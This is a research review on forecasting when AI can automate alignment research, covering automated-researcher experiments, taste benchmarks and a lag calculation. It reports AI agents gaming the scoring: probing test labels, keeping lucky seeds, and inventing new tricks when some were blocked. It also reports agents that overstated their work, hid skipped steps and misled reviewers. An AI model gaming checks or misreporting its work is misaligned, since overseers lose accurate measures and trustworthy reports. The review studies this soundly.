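Jan Leike had published a more hopeful view in January 2026, in *Alignment is not solved*. He thinks people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust more than themselves to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. They could understand the model's work because it would be at a human level in their own field. The model could work out how to align a superintelligence if people could eventually have done so.

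Leike bases his optimism partly on how easily researchers have corrected current models. One measure is automated auditing, in which an AI agent tries to get a model to misbehave and another model judges the result. Anthropic's models improved a great deal by this measure between May and November 2025. Leike calls automated auditing the best metric available but very imperfect. He also describes present work as alignment "on easy mode" because people can still understand what models write.

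He also acknowledges the main weakness, which is that his team spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. The team's best guess is that reasoning doesn't help much on the fuzzy tasks for which it has labels. But he thinks researchers can work around models' poor judgement by training them on examples of good judgement, having them try many ideas and keep the best, and asking them to repeat the most interesting experiments. He adds that such judgement calls take up only a very small fraction of researchers' time.

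That last point is a reason to expect a large gain in speed, but it doesn't show that the choices are unimportant. Suppose judgement takes 5% of a researcher's time and AI does everything else. The researcher could then complete up to 20 times as many projects, but only by spending the whole working day on judgement. A flawed assumption would also affect 20 times as much research.

Jacob Pfau, who later co-wrote the Institute's paper, raised three objections in a comment on the essay. He argued that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that a field run by one model would lose this protection. For example, if five independent reviewers each miss a flaw 30% of the time, all five miss it 0.2% of the time. Five copies of one model with the same blind spot could all miss it nearly 30% of the time.

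He also argued that research requires judgement throughout, so people can't isolate the fuzzy parts and check only those. Third, he worried that as models moved beyond what people can do, they would lose the guidance of human examples and depend more on people's unreliable preferences.

Leike agreed that correlated errors are a concern. He expects a period in which AI does most of the work while people still evaluate the important results. He thinks people could then notice shared errors and change the models' instructions to avoid them. He replied that most of the small judgement calls don't matter much, and that a model at human level could learn from data collected from alignment researchers. But he called improving performance on fuzzy tasks one of the biggest weak points of the plan, and repeated that "we haven't made much progress on" it.

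Pfau answered that a model which reads and produces huge amounts of research will develop intuitions it can't explain about which research is promising, as experienced scientists do. People would then have to choose between following judgements they can't inspect and accepting much slower progress. The two largely agree about how models perform now, but disagree about whether people will notice shared errors while they can still follow the research.

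### Nine agents and a metric

The best evidence that AI can already do some alignment research comes from a problem with a score. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described an experiment at Anthropic on how a weak model can train a stronger one. The problem resembles that of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

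PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's accuracy, c is the strong student's accuracy after training on correct answers, and s is the student's accuracy after learning only from the weak teacher. If w were 60% and c were 80%, a student that reached 70% would have a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, and reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

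The agents could submit as many answers as they liked for scoring on the test data, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. Agents trained from many random starting points and kept whichever run scored best. They also changed their answer to a single test question and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

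Tests on new data are therefore more informative. The agents' best method also worked for judging solutions to mathematics and programming problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the score rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. The team suspects it extracted too little information from the larger model, so the method itself may not be at fault.

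One reader objected to Leike's use of PGR as a measure of progress because a number that researchers can compute may not reflect the hard part of the problem. That objection applies here too. The experiment had a score only because the researchers knew the correct labels and hid them from the agents. When a model actually knows more than its supervisors, nobody has those labels. Wen and colleagues call the problem "outcome-gradable", unlike most alignment research today, and expect the main difficulty to shift from having ideas to designing good metrics.

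Chen, Wen and Kirchner's broader follow-up that August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten, the best method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

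The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, but the comparison was uneven. Each person had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. More strikingly, in about 60 hours the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 found training data that closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72%.

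Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. They warn, citing the Institute's paper, that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They also found that optimising for a single benchmark did not produce improvements that carried over to other tests. Using several benchmarks protects better against this, but people still have to decide what they should measure.

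### Safety projects without a ready-made score

In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to automate small safety projects with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. His agents completed fairly straightforward tasks that would take a person a day to a few weeks. The main obstacle was the agents' poor judgement. They made somewhat bad choices or thought a result was good when it wasn't. He often compensated by having them do the project much more thoroughly, which added a lot of low-value work. He expected that AI would soon be able to do many weeks of safety research if someone specified most of it well.

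He was also concerned that it was hard to know what the agents had done. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which he published that April, describes how the agents oversold their work, played down problems and sometimes cheated. For example, he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that "B is A". Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its report. When he asked such an agent directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not.

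Having a second AI review the work helped only partly. Misleading write-ups sometimes convinced the reviewer, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told it to look for the kind of cheating that had occurred. Reviewers' ratings could be poor guides to progress, because the agents that cheated achieved less but looked better. His impression was that models were improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially when the work was hard to check.

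This is one person's experience with models that newer ones have replaced. He gave them unusually difficult tasks and let them work alone for long periods, which he thinks made the problems more frequent. His predictions can be tested later. He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, and 45% that it would almost disappear. But he thought something similar would very likely persist on work where experts often disagree and checking the work isn't much easier than doing it.

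### Choosing experiments

Researchers call the judgement that guides research "taste". *TastyBench* divides it into strategic taste, which is choosing a good problem, and tactical taste, which is designing experiments and interpreting their results. Tactical taste is easier to measure if the problem has a score.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured it in *TasteVal* with eight AI research tasks. The model under test described an experiment but wrote no code. A fixed coding agent carried out the experiment, and the model used the results to choose the next one, with a limit of 40 hours on one powerful processor. At least two human experts tried each task under the same conditions, and the best of them set the standard.

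The main measure compared computing time, so a model that reaches the expert's score in 20 hours when the expert took 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the human cost. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. But their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of time, have doubled only every 14.6 months and show no acceleration. These two rates of improvement in taste differ almost fivefold, and a forecaster using the study has to choose between them.

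To test what happens without a clear score, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method on four of the tasks and told the models only that a score existed.

| Model | Multiplier with the scoring method | Multiplier without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Hiding the method roughly halved performance, but the newer model still improved on the older one by a factor of about nine, compared with eight when the method was visible. This suggests that a clear score raised performance without speeding up improvement, which counts against the claim that it does both. The uncertainty is large, with only two models and four tasks. The testers could also still grade the work, because they had a score that the models could not see.

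The study does not cover choosing a problem, and the models found few new ideas. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so the tasks may not have required one. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from chance. The best experts measured early on how much results varied between runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

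### Choosing directions

Strategic taste is much harder to grade. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement rose to 68% when pairs of researchers had discussed their scores and felt strongly about them. It was 77% in the final set of 92 comparisons, which included only proposals whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

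Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences in 60% of these comparisons. Nearly all the other models scored close to chance, including Opus 5, which had about equalled the best expert on four of the *TasteVal* tasks. With so few comparisons, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a low score shows that a model disagrees with experienced researchers, but not that its choices would have led to worse research.

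Another test points to some improvement. Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history* (2026) reports that Anthropic selected 129 decisions from real working sessions and asked models what to do next. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the human choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic had picked moments when the person could have chosen better, so 64% doesn't mean the model generally has better judgement than people. The difference between the two models is more informative, because both were tested on the same decisions.

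There is even less evidence on judging proxies and combining evidence. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks for the kind of argument used in philosophy and in thinking about the future of AI, where experiments offer little practical feedback. Such benchmarks may eventually provide a trend, but their scores still depend on somebody's view of what makes an argument good.

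### Calculating the lag

A forecaster who has no direct trend for alignment research has to use one from another field. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks we should assume that automating alignment research will be about as hard as automating other sophisticated intellectual work, unless we have a specific reason to expect otherwise. He thinks the difficulty of evaluating alignment research is one such reason. The trend for software is therefore a reasonable starting point, but it is likely to give dates that are too early.

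Suppose AI's time horizon on hard-to-grade work is H and doubles every d months. It will reach tasks of length T after

t = d × log₂(T / H)

If the horizon on easily checked work is 20 times as long, closing that gap takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 doublings. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the lag is about 15 months.

The factor of 20 is Greenblatt's estimate for two sets of software tasks, not a measurement of alignment research. The true gap could be much larger, but the lag depends more on the doubling time. Raising the factor to 200 would add less than a year to the lag, while tripling the doubling time would add two and a half years.

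Greenblatt gives a reason to expect slower doubling. He thinks judgement improves mainly through pretraining, except where developers have done a lot of reinforcement learning, and that pretraining has advanced perhaps two or three times more slowly than AI overall. The table shows what this would imply for illustrative starting horizons of 8 hours on hard-to-grade work and 160 hours, about a working month, on easily checked work. The horizon on easily checked work doubles every 3.5 months throughout, so it reaches a working year (2,000 hours) in about 13 months.

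| Doubling time on hard-to-grade work | Wait for month-long tasks | Wait for year-long tasks | Lag behind checkable work on year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 15 months | 28 months | 15 months |
| 7 months | 30 months | 56 months | 43 months |
| 10.5 months | 45 months | 84 months | 71 months |

With equal doubling times, the lag stays at 15 months for tasks of any length. If hard-to-grade work improves more slowly, the lag grows as the tasks get longer. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the disputed claim that the rates differ. Software provides only weak evidence that checkable work improves faster, and the small test with hidden scores found no difference, so a forecaster can't rule out any row of the table.

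The slower rows may also be out of date. Greenblatt thought pretraining might speed up in 2026, and METR analysed OpenAI's figures and found that the loss began to fall about seven times as fast that February. If judgement comes mainly from pretraining, it may now be improving faster than he estimated. Nobody has yet shown that the faster fall in loss has improved judgement in research.

### When AI can do the work, and when people can tell

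The formula assumes that somebody can score the attempts. METR can calculate a time horizon only because it knows which attempts succeeded. If people can't tell whether a model has correctly judged a proxy, they can't measure H for that work, however good the model is.

A forecast for alignment research needs two dates, one for when AI can do the work and one for when people can tell that it has. For most milestones in the record, these dates are close together. Everyone knew that Deep Blue had won as soon as the match ended, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after he released it. The short gap is partly a selection effect, because a milestone gets an agreed date only if people can recognise success.

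When recognition is difficult, a milestone can be reached long before it is recognized. A driverless car can be safer than a human driver for years before it has covered the hundreds of millions of miles needed to demonstrate a lower death rate. People still disagree about when, or whether, a computer first wrote the kind of admired music that Simon and Newell predicted in 1957. Such cases are a better guide than chess to recognition in alignment research, but there are few of them.

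The record is more useful for forecasting ability. Models learned conversation by imitation, without any check on their answers, which is good reason not to assume that fuzzy work must come last. Published papers give models less to imitate than conversation transcripts do. But Wen and colleagues point out that automated researchers record every dead end by default, and that later models could learn from these logs. This could help models reach human level even on work that nobody can score, though people might not be able to confirm it.

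Apparent progress doesn't settle the second date. Suppose half of a model's safety arguments are sound, and reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones, or 75% overall. If a better model made sound arguments 80% of the time, the acceptance rate would rise to 84%. It would also rise to 84% if the model got no better at the work but became persuasive enough that reviewers accepted 78% of its unsound arguments. Reviewers who see only their acceptance rate can't distinguish these cases, even though 86% of the accepted arguments are sound in the first and only 54% in the second.

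Jiaxin Wen's 2024 study of preference training found the second pattern on a small scale, when models became more convincing without becoming more accurate. The researchers could detect this because they had the correct answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest several ways to get correct answers to questions that require research judgement. One is to give models records of research projects that finished after the models' training data ends, and see whether they reach the conclusions people eventually reached. Another is to use work that specialists can judge but non-specialists can't, and test whether a method of oversight helps the non-specialists judge it correctly. They also propose hiding errors in a collection of papers and measuring how many of them a team of reviewers finds with AI's help.

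Researchers could use these tests to track recognition separately over time, which the historical record doesn't allow. A team might find, for example, that reviewers caught 60% of the planted errors one year and 80% in harder papers the next. But the tests can include only errors that somebody already knows about, so a high score wouldn't show how many errors nobody has thought to look for.
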